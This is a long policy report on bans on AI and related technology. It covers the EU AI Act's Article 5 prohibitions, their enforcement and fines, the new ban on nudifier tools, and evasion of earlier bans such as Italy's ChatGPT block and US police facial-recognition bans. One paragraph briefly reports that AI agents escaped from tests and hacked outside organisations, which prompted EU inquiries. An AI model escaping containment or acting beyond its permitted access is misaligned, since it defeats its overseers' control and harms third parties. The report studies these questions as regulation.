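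Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how users can get around a ban on a service that remains available abroad. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a much smaller initial fall, of 8.7%. It also found that Italian searches for "VPN", software that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't show how many evaded the ban.

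ChatGPT had a single supplier, which a government could order to stop offering it. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over who supplies the model, because anyone with suitable computers can run it or offer it to others. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting AI models in early 2025, most of them serving openly released models, and 90 by the end of the year. Some models had more than 20 hosts each. Closing one host would only send its customers to another, and people who run a model on their own machines don't need a host.

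A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of advanced AI models. Publication is easy to see and few developers can train such models, so the government could enforce the ban against them. But it would have to act before the weights were released, and its ban wouldn't reach developers abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both based in China, release their models openly. Once residents had downloaded a model, the government would have to find every copy to keep them from using it.

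## Which AI practices does the EU ban, and has the ban been enforced?

In February 2025 the European Union banned eight AI practices under Article 5 of the AI Act. In August 2026 its regulators gained the power to punish companies that break the bans, but they appear not to have fined anyone by early December 2026. The Act was the first law in the world to set such bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Earlier "red lines" for AI mostly came from companies' own commitments and other non-binding rules.

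Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies, so a company may own software that its managers can't legally use on their staff. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to research on systems that haven't reached the market, or to people's private use. The private-use exemption covers someone who runs facial recognition at home, but not the company that sold them the software.

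### The eight original prohibitions

The table follows the overview in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The last column shows roughly how many pages of the guidelines explain each ban. Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

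| Practice | What makes it illegal | Exceptions | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | None | 32, with the next |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | The system exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same effect on behaviour and the same threshold of harm | None | See above |
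| Social scoring | A score based on social behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated context | None | 14 |
| Predicting crimes | The system predicts whether a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime | 13 |
| Face scraping | The system builds or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of images | None | 3 |
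| Emotion recognition | The system infers people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | 10 |
| Biometric categorisation | The system uses biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data | 5 |
| Live remote identification | Police identify people at a distance in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and specific threats, with authorisation | 40 |

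Only three of the eight bans are close to bright-line rules. The clearest is the ban on untargeted face scraping, although a regulator still has to decide what counts as "untargeted". The bans on biometric categorisation and on emotion recognition at work are nearly as clear, because each forbids a kind of inference whether or not it harms anyone. A company that sorts photographs of people by their apparent religion breaks the law even if nobody looks at the results.

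The ban on predicting crimes makes it illegal for police to use software that scores a person's risk of offending solely from details such as age, address and personality. The same score may be legal if it supports an officer's assessment of facts directly linked to a crime, so someone has to judge whether the officer really relied on those facts. The ban generally doesn't cover software that ranks neighbourhoods instead of people, or predictions about companies.

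The ban on live remote identification works much like a licence in countries that allow the exceptions. More than half of the 40 pages deal with the safeguards attached to those exceptions. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the authorities each time they use it.

The other three bans require judgement in every case. Under the full manipulation clause, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, a regulator must show that the technique "appreciably" impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, that it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or somebody else. A shopping chatbot that lies about low stock to sell a €30 jumper might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the last. The same lie used to sell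 a ruinous loan might meet all three.

The ban on social scoring also requires judgment. A bank that scores borrowers on how they repaid earlier loans is using data related to the decision, so its system is high-risk rather than banned. A welfare office that cut someone's benefits over unreturned library books would violate the ban. In many cases between these, a regulator has to decide whether two contexts are related or whether a penalty is out of proportion to the behaviour.

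The guidelines can't settle such questions because they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and it needs a case first. The ban on scraping faces is already clear, but in less clear cases companies have to guess whether their products are banned until the court rules.

### Where the law changes instrument

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans some uses of emotion recognition and lists others as high-risk, depending on where they happen. For example, a call centre breaks the ban if it uses AI to infer from its workers' voices whether they are angry, but a system that listens only to callers is classed as high-risk.

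Under the AI Act alone, a call centre currently can't use emotion-recognition software on its workers, but it can use the same software on its customers with little more than a notice. The Act has required that notice since August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and will require little else until its main high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

*Forbudt brug af AI*, from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education: AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data, and its use in these settings can lead to surveillance and discrimination. The first reason doesn't explain why the EU bans the practice there but regulates it by other means elsewhere, since software that misreads faces in an office will also misread them in a shop. The second explains it better, because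 a shopper who dislikes being watched can leave, while an employee would have to give up a job and a pupil often can't leave at all.

The ban also has limits within the workplace. The Danish agency counts joy, sorrow and embarrassment as emotions, but not tiredness or pain, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off. The ban also applies only when emotions are inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. Software that searched the wording of employees' emails for signs of unhappiness would seem to fall outside the ban, although it might be just as intrusive.

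The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, which is odd if the reason for it is power over people. A migrant questioned at a border is less free to walk away than most employees. Several respondents to a public consultation made this point and asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration. In its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of evidence that high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Those rules weren't in force, so no such evidence could have existed, and with the postponement none can exist before about 2028.

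### Are some practices wrong by nature?

The Commission justifies all the bans on the ground that these practices "by their inherent nature" violate fundamental rights and the EU values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the arguments about selection, judgment-proof developers and the cost of detection, this one doesn't depend on how much anyone gains from a practice, or on whether a charge or a licence would work.

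In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to, such as keeping their feelings private from an employer. Under a property rule, the employer must buy permission at a price the worker accepts. Under a liability rule, the employer may go ahead without permission but must pay damages that a court sets. Under an inalienability rule, the worker can't sell permission. The ban on emotion recognition at work is an inalienability rule, because a worker's consent doesn't make the practice legal.

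Calabresi and Melamed offered several reasons for such a rule, some of them economic. A sale may harm third parties who can't practically join the bargain. It may also distress others in a way that can't be measured in money, as when people are upset to learn that someone has sold a kidney. Or the law may be protecting people from their own choices, including ones they know they would regret.

A workplace example shows the harm to third parties. Suppose an employer offers 100 workers €50 a month each to let a camera read their moods. The most cheerful accept first, since they have nothing to hide. The employer then begins to suspect that those who refused are unhappy, so the next most cheerful accept too, and this continues until only the unhappiest are left. Because refusing now suggests unhappiness, the employer can stop paying the €50. All the workers may end up worse off than under a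 ban, even though they each agreed.

Defenders of rights usually go further, arguing that using AI to read a worker's emotions wrongs her even if the employer gains more than she loses and nobody else is affected. They object to a regulator weighing her dignity against the firm's productivity in each case, because that treats her dignity as something productivity could outweigh. This is an argument for settling the matter once, in legislation, with a rule instead of a standard.

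Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied to arguments of this type in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They hold that policy should depend only on people's well-being, and that giving independent weight to anything else can make everyone worse off. For example, a legislator might prefer one of two policies because it respects a right, even though each person would be equally well off under either. If the other policy were changed to give everyone a small enough extra benefit, the legislator would still choose the first, leaving everyone worse off than under the second.

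Their view allows for many bans. If people feel humiliated when a machine reads their faces, the humiliation counts as a loss of well-being like any other. Kaplow and Shavell also accept that ideas of fairness can be useful rules of thumb. But they reject a ban that its supporters would keep even if it helped nobody.

A defender of rights can answer that well-being is not all that matters, and won't be persuaded by a proof that starts by comparing well-being. The disagreement may have little practical bearing on Article 5, because cases in which everybody would gain from a banned practice must be rare, and emotion recognition at work is unlikely to be one. The two sides are more likely to disagree about a practice with large benefits and consenting subjects.

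Article 5 looks more like the result of weighing benefits against harms than a list of absolute rights. Legislators seem to have done this weighing once, for whole classes of use, and then forbidden regulators to do it again. An employer may still read emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may scan crowds for a kidnapped child. These exceptions would be hard to explain if the practices were wrong whatever their benefits. The AI Act also doesn't stop armies and intelligence services from doing any of the eight things it bans, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. A welfare economist could support this approach too, provided the weighing was done well.

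### The Commission's first review

The Commission must review the list of bans every year, and it sent its first report to Parliament and the Council in May 2026. It set two conditions for considering a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by the existing bans, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Neither condition concerns who gains from the practice or how easily a regulator could detect it, the two factors that determined the choice between a ban and a charge in the example of the hundred developers.

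The European Commission drew on three kinds of evidence, including the views of member states, most of which saw no need for changes, and a public consultation held in the summer of 2025. The consultation received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and most did not ask for the removal of any existing one. The Commission described a "significant number" as satisfied with the list, but it included people who had skipped the question, so the consultation is weaker evidence of support for the bans than it might appear.

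The third source was a database of AI incidents that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles mostly from the news. The Commission sorted the 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission examined around 30% more closely. About two thirds of those, or some 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or were close enough that the Commission considered whether they did.

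That is about a fifth of all the incidents, but it isn't a count of violations. Many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries were often too short for the Commission to tell whether a ban would apply. Journalists are also more likely to report visible harms, such as a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, than hidden ones, such as an employer's secret use of mood-tracking software.

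The Commission found one clear gap, which is that the bans on manipulation and exploitation didn't cover systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Lawmakers were already working on the ban that took effect this December.

Article 5 covers fraud less clearly, even though fraud was the best candidate for a ban in the earlier discussion of selection. It applies to AI scam tools only through its clauses on manipulation and exploitation. For a tool that deepfakes a relative asking for money, for example, a regulator would have to show significant financial harm and a plausible causal link between the tool and that harm. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret "significant" before it decides whether the clauses are enough.

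One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. To the Commission, other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, though it promised to keep monitoring it. It published that view in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face.

On most other questions the Commission concluded it was too early to tell because of "a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions". When it wrote the report, regulators couldn't yet enforce the bans, and some countries hadn't finished choosing the authorities that would do so. It expected a more substantial evaluation once the bans had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. The bans had applied for fifteen months by the time it published the report, but without enforcement there was still little to evaluate.

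Even when the Commission finds a gap in Article 5, it can't fill it alone, because changing the article requires new legislation that Parliament and the Council must agree to. The Commission can, however, change the list of high-risk uses itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas already listed and is at least as risky as the uses already there.

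This difference gives the bans some protection from lobbying, since a company that wants one removed has to persuade two institutions in public. It also makes mistakes slow to correct, whether the law bans too much or too little. But legislation can move quickly. When the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, it included no new bans. Members of Parliament and national governments pressed for some, and the amended law passed the following July.

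### Penalties

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, Article 99 of the Act sets the limit at the lower of the two. The actual fine depends on the case, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Even if regulators detected only one violation in ten, the maximum expected fine would be €70 million, more than most companies could hope to gain from using AI to infer their employees' emotions.

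But under the rule for small companies, a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can't be fined more than €140,000. If it earned €300,000 from a banned product, it would still make money even if regulators were certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine. An authority could also order the product off the market, which might matter more to the start-up than the fine. The lower limit makes sense where it protects a small firm from being ruined for misjudging what "significant harm" means. It is harder to defend for face scraping, where the ban is clear and a few engineers could do a lot of damage.

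### Who enforces the bans

The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, but sources differ on when regulators could first enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities, while the Commission gives August 2, 2026. Either way, regulators could not lawfully have imposed fines in the first six months, and reports of AI Act fines from early 2026 are suspect. About a year after the bans took effect, the Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them.

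Three kinds of authority now share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle everything else. So the AI Office would investigate OpenAI's ChatGPT, but a national authority would investigate a small firm's classroom software built on the same model.

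Many countries have divided their share of enforcement further, among several regulators. In Denmark, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the digital agency supervises five of the bans, the data protection authority supervises those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the courts' administration also has a role. Ireland's government proposed in February 2026 to involve the country's central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data protection commission. A workplace inspector may well be better than a data lawyer at spotting a banned camera in a warehouse. But a company that breaks two of the bans could fall under two regulators, each with limited staff and each expecting the other to act.

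The AI Office has an online tool for reporting suspected violations by the companies it supervises, and a separate, secure whistleblowing channel for people who work with AI providers. But a worker can't report a camera above her desk for reading her expression if she doesn't know it does so. Most of the eight bans cover practices that are similarly hidden, so regulators will have to rely largely on insiders and inspections.

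### The record so far

In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). This seems to be the only concrete enforcement step under Article 5 that any authority had made public by early December.

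The best-known investigation under the AI Act concerns the duties on general-purpose models rather than the banned practices. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The possible fines are up to 3% of yearly sales, the ceiling for breaches of the general-purpose model duties. The Act's research exemption may protect the companies, since the incidents happened during testing.

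Older laws have produced more enforcement. European data protection authorities had already fined Clearview AI for scraping faces before the AI Act existed, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several of the practices Article 5 bans had previously led to action under data protection law. It is therefore difficult to say what the new bans have added. A company that stopped scraping in 2025 may have done so because of Article 5, the earlier fines, or the fact that scraping had never made it much money.

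Four months without a fine is also a short time for this sort of law. In the autumn, the Commission was still consulting on how its investigations should work. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to fine a company. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Office has also said that it prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues when it has doubts about a general-purpose model. If it handles banned practices the same way, some companies may quietly withdraw a product after talking to the regulator, and the public record will never show that the ban had any effect.

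## Can a ban stay clear when the system has many uses?

Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 require some judgment from regulators, which is hard to avoid when one system has many uses. An image model that can generate an artistic nude can usually also undress a classmate in a photograph, so a law against the second use has to specify how much the model's maker must do to prevent it. The EU faced this problem when it wrote its bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

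### When is a rule worth writing?

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explains the choice between the two by asking when somebody does the work of deciding what the law requires. Legislators who write a rule do it in advance, so a rule costs more to write. A standard leaves the work to whoever judges a case, so it is cheap to write but costs more each time somebody applies it. Companies apply the law too, whenever they pay a lawyer to predict what a court will call reasonable. Leaving aside how well people behave under each, a rule is cheaper if:

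number of times people apply the law × saving each time > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a precise rule on image filters costs €3 million more to write than a standard, because officials have to test the filters first. If the rule saves €20,000 in legal advice and expert evidence each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than 150 times. Kaplow adds that a rule may improve behaviour. If finding out what the law requires is expensive, some people won't bother, and the law will have less effect on what they do.

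The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often similar cases come up. If every case is different, legislators who write detailed rules waste effort on situations that never arise. A rule suits the use of AI to undress people in photographs, because people do it in huge numbers and nearly all the cases are alike. A standard is better for safeguards on image models, since models differ and users keep finding new ways around the filters. A law that required one particular filter could be out of date before it took effect. But a standard can become something like a rule over time, because people in a similar position learn from the first decision what they have to do.

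Critics often complain that rules prohibit too much or too little, a problem Kaplow attributes to simple rules rather than to rules in general. A limit of 100 km/h forbids a careful driver from doing 110 on an empty road but lets a careless one do 95 in fog. Legislators could set different limits for different weather, and a judge applying a standard could ignore the fog. A fair comparison is between a rule and a standard that take account of the same facts.

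A law could ban any image model that produces a nude of a real person in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts on a fixed list of prompts. A popular model that failed once in 2,000 attempts would pass, although at 20 million attempts a month it would make 10,000 such images. A hobbyist's model that failed once in 100 attempts would be illegal, although at 500 attempts a month it would make only five. Legislators could make the rule account for the number of users, but a company could still train its model to refuse the listed prompts and little else.

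### How the EU came to ban nudifiers

A nudifier is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that require only an email address and provide the first few pictures free. Nudifiers had caused scandals for years, but the scandal that drew the most attention involved Grok, a general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, X's users used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

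On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This was in effect a fee, which is a weak safeguard when the most eager users do the most harm, because anyone set on humiliating an ex-girlfriend could pay it. The British government called the change insulting. Within a week the company said it had also stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In February, 61 privacy authorities from around the world issued a joint statement on image generators built into social media, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

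While EU governments were negotiating this year's amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, Spain proposed adding a ban. The replies appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium and Ireland supported the idea, though Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland didn't want any new prohibitions in the package, because they could delay the rest of it.

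Negotiators agreed on the text on May 7, 2026, the same month the Commission reported that the existing prohibitions didn't cover these systems. In EDRi's joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), digital rights groups complained that legislators had rushed the bans and bypassed the yearly review that the Act provides for this purpose. Their concern about consultation is reasonable. But the review can only lead to a proposal, so using it would probably have taken much longer.

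### A standard of care inside the ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The parallel ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent.

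Most of the new ban reads like a rule, and it covers too little, as rules often do. The regulation lists specific intimate parts and excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. The ban would generally allow a tool that made only pictures like these, however humiliating they were.

The drafters worked harder to avoid banning too much. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, or edits to an existing intimate picture that make it no more revealing, such as a change of background. Doctors may use AI to depict the body of an unconscious patient. The ban on child abuse material allows police work and testing of a system's safeguards, but only where national law provides a defence. A developer may therefore need to check its own country's criminal law before it tests whether its model can break the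 ban.

A further paragraph limits the ban on offering such a system and distinguishes nudifiers from general image models. If making the forbidden material is the system's "intended purpose", the provider can't put the system on the EU market. A regulator can often prove that purpose from the provider's own website. The ban covers a system built for other purposes only if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't take significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse.

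The second condition is a standard of care. To apply it, a regulator has to decide how much care the provider owed and how much it took, as a court does in a negligence case, though the regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. The condition therefore lacks the main practical advantage of a bright-line ban, that a breach is easy to prove.

Legislators had two clearer options. They could have banned every system able to make such images, but that would have outlawed nearly all capable image models, because determined users can trick most of them into making one. They could also have banned only systems built to make such images, but that would have missed Grok. They needed a standard, though it was less clear, to cover Grok without banning every similar system.

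Even the ban on purpose-built systems is not entirely clear. A provider may offer an app for making nude pictures of people who agree to it, and the regulation's preamble says that such a system should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The provider of a nudifier can therefore claim to serve only consenting adults. That claim is weak if the only check is a box ticked by the person uploading the photograph, who may not be the person in it. But a regulator may have to decide what counts as a reliable check.

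### What counts as reasonable?

The preamble's examples of safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking prompts, scanning pictures before users see them, watching for abuse and acting on complaints. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also account for foreseeable tricks that don't require significant technical changes to the model.

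OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for a nude of a real person, but Köver notes that users can get around these blocks. One workaround probably doesn't prove a breach, because the law requires providers to reduce the likelihood of such images far enough, not to zero. Nobody yet knows how far is enough. The threshold will also keep changing because it depends on the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may not be in a year, even if the law is not amended.

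EDRi and its partners worry that uncertainty like this will make companies block too much. A provider that risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover for blocking too little, but only annoyed customers for blocking too much, will tend to filter borderline content. That could include sexual health information, legal adult content and the work of content moderators. The groups accept that separating purpose-built systems from general ones is important in theory, but they say companies shouldn't be liable simply because third parties can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system.

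The adopted text partly meets this objection because it makes the provider responsible for poor safeguards, not for every misuse. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, two policy staff at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had welcomed a ban in April in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) but asked that it leave legitimate uses alone. AlgorithmWatch was especially concerned about developers who release their models openly. If the law made these developers responsible for anything a stranger might do with a model, they might stop releasing models, leaving the market to a few large companies.

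The law deals with open models partly by shifting responsibility. According to Köver, somebody who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it. This is fair to the original developer, but it moves the duty from a company that a regulator can find to people the regulator may never identify. The original developer still has to take reasonable measures, and under the preamble, what counts as reasonable depends on how it released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a filter the same day, but one that has published the weights can't change the copies people already have.

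The European Commission has responded to the complaint about vagueness with draft guidelines. It published them on the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies had known the text of the law since July, but they had to comply from the first day without final guidance on what "reasonable" means.

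In Kaplow's terms, guidelines serve partly as a rule after legislators have passed a standard. They will help most if they describe particular cases, such as an open model with a removable filter, and specify whether each is banned. They won't bind the courts, so the first contested decisions may matter more.

### How Britain and the United States treat the same images

Other laws avoid the problem of general models by regulating someone else. The table compares them with the EU ban.

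| Law | Whom it targets | What someone has to show | Does it cover a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Providers and professional users of AI systems | The system is meant for such images, or makes them foreseeably and lacks reasonable safeguards | Yes, if its safeguards are poor |
| UK offence of creating images | The person who makes or requests the image | That person acted intentionally, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | No, only its users |
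| UK plan for nudification tools | Suppliers of the tools | The tool is designed for such images | Probably not |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish the images, and platforms | Someone published without consent, or a platform missed the deadline for removal | No, only what users post |
| Civil claims | Whoever the victim can find and sue | Usually who caused the harm, and how much | Possibly |

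Britain relies mainly on criminal law. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to make an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. This covers a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate at home, which the AI Act leaves out because it exempts private use. In January 2026 the government also told Parliament that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw the supply of tools designed to make such images. That ban would be clearer than the EU's, but it would have missed Grok, which xAI designed to do many other things, so the government would need other laws for chatbots like it.

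The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The 48-hour deadline is a good example of a rule because anyone can check whether a platform has met it. But 48 hours may be too short to check whether a complaint is true, and a platform can always meet the deadline by deleting everything it receives complaints about.

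Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They object that the EU's older rules apply only after the harm, rely on victims to find the images, and place the strictest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. The first two objections apply equally to a 48-hour limit, because a victim's colleagues may have seen an image by the time she finds and reports it.

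Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and reported that sexual deepfakes depicted or were associated with 50 of them, including about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier. A duty to remove images could help the eight, but there may be no manipulated images of the 22 to remove yet, so a ban on nudifiers would do more for them.

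Victims can also sue. The EU bans leave national remedies in place, and the Commission says people can enforce the bans directly in court. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* suggests examining whether victims should get compensation from platforms that remove images too slowly. But most of the reasons liability fails apply here too. The person who made the image may be anonymous, or a schoolboy with no money, and the site may be abroad. Suing a large AI company avoids those problems but leaves open how much care the company owed. In January 2026, a woman who said Grok had made sexual images of her sued xAI in New York.

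The harm is also hard to measure in money. The DEFIANCE Act, which the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims claim a fixed $150,000 from people who knowingly make or share such images, or $250,000 if the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would not have to prove a dollar value for their humiliation, but they would still have to find someone to sue.

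### The first days of the EU ban

On the morning of December 2, nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, said that a ban nobody enforces "is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

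Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing a real one. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up for users to confirm that they had consent.

The test doesn't prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people and an invented woman can't refuse consent. But it does show that part of a visible activity can be hidden. Anyone can see that a nudifier is online, but not whether it would stop a user who uploaded a picture of his neighbour. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photographs donated by volunteers. Volunteers could consent to the test without the tester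 telling the site.

So far the clearest breaches seem to be the hardest to punish. It should be easy to prove that a site offering to undress anyone breaks the ban, but its owners may be abroad, and if the company is small, the fine can't exceed 7% of its turnover. The companies behind the big general models are easy to find and can pay, but a regulator would first have to show that their safeguards were unreasonable. National preparations also vary. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, Köver reports, while the Austrian Green party said on the ban's first day that Austria still hadn't named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026).

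The Commission has started with companies that nudifiers depend on. On December 2 it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these tools out of their app stores, search results and social networks. These companies can do a lot to restrict apps, because most people install software from one of two stores. They have less control over websites, which people can visit directly. Mantzarlis found that the sites also rely on ordinary internet companies such as Cloudflare, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model, so its Chinese developer, Alibaba, can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

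The ban is three days old, too new to judge. Researchers can compare next year's traffic with October's, but even a sharp fall would not show that all the users who left had given up. Some might have moved to smaller sites, hidden their location with a VPN or started running an open model at home. Surveys of victims would be better evidence, because they would cover the images however people made them.

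## What happened when facial recognition and AI chip exports were banned?

The EU's ban on nudifiers is only days old, but other bans have a longer record. American cities began banning police use of facial recognition in 2019, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. European regulators have spent years ordering Clearview AI to stop scraping faces. Clearview is especially useful for comparison because it has ignored orders in Europe but apparently obeyed one in the United States.

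### Police facial recognition in American cities

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Nearby Berkeley and Oakland soon did the same, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024), as did Boston, Austin and some smaller cities.

These bans apply to a city's own officers, who may still be able to ask a neighbouring force with the software to run a search. In 2024 the Washington Post found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to do this. San Francisco's officers did so at least five times, without finding a match, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Some of these requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. Austin's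 officers made at least 13 requests from 2020 onwards. Several people were arrested as a result, according to FindBiometrics' *Police circumvent FRT bans by asking neighbors for help*.

Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that the city's police later admitted to getting around the ban six times. The nonprofit Secure Justice sued in July 2024, alleging that officers had broken the ban many times over four years. But when the Post's investigation came out, the department said it had faced no consequences from the city, and finding more breaches won't deter anyone if there is no penalty for them.

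Police also disagreed about whether asking a neighbouring force for a search broke a ban. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), a spokesman for the police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said their ban let them use a match as evidence if it came from another police force, but not from a business. The police chief in Northampton thought both were allowed, although a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that city's law contained no exceptions. In Boston, an aide to the councillor who wrote the ban confirmed that officers might have access through other agencies. A rule that police may not use facial recognition doesn't settle whether an officer who receives a match has used it. A city could settle this by also forbidding officers to request a search or act on a match.

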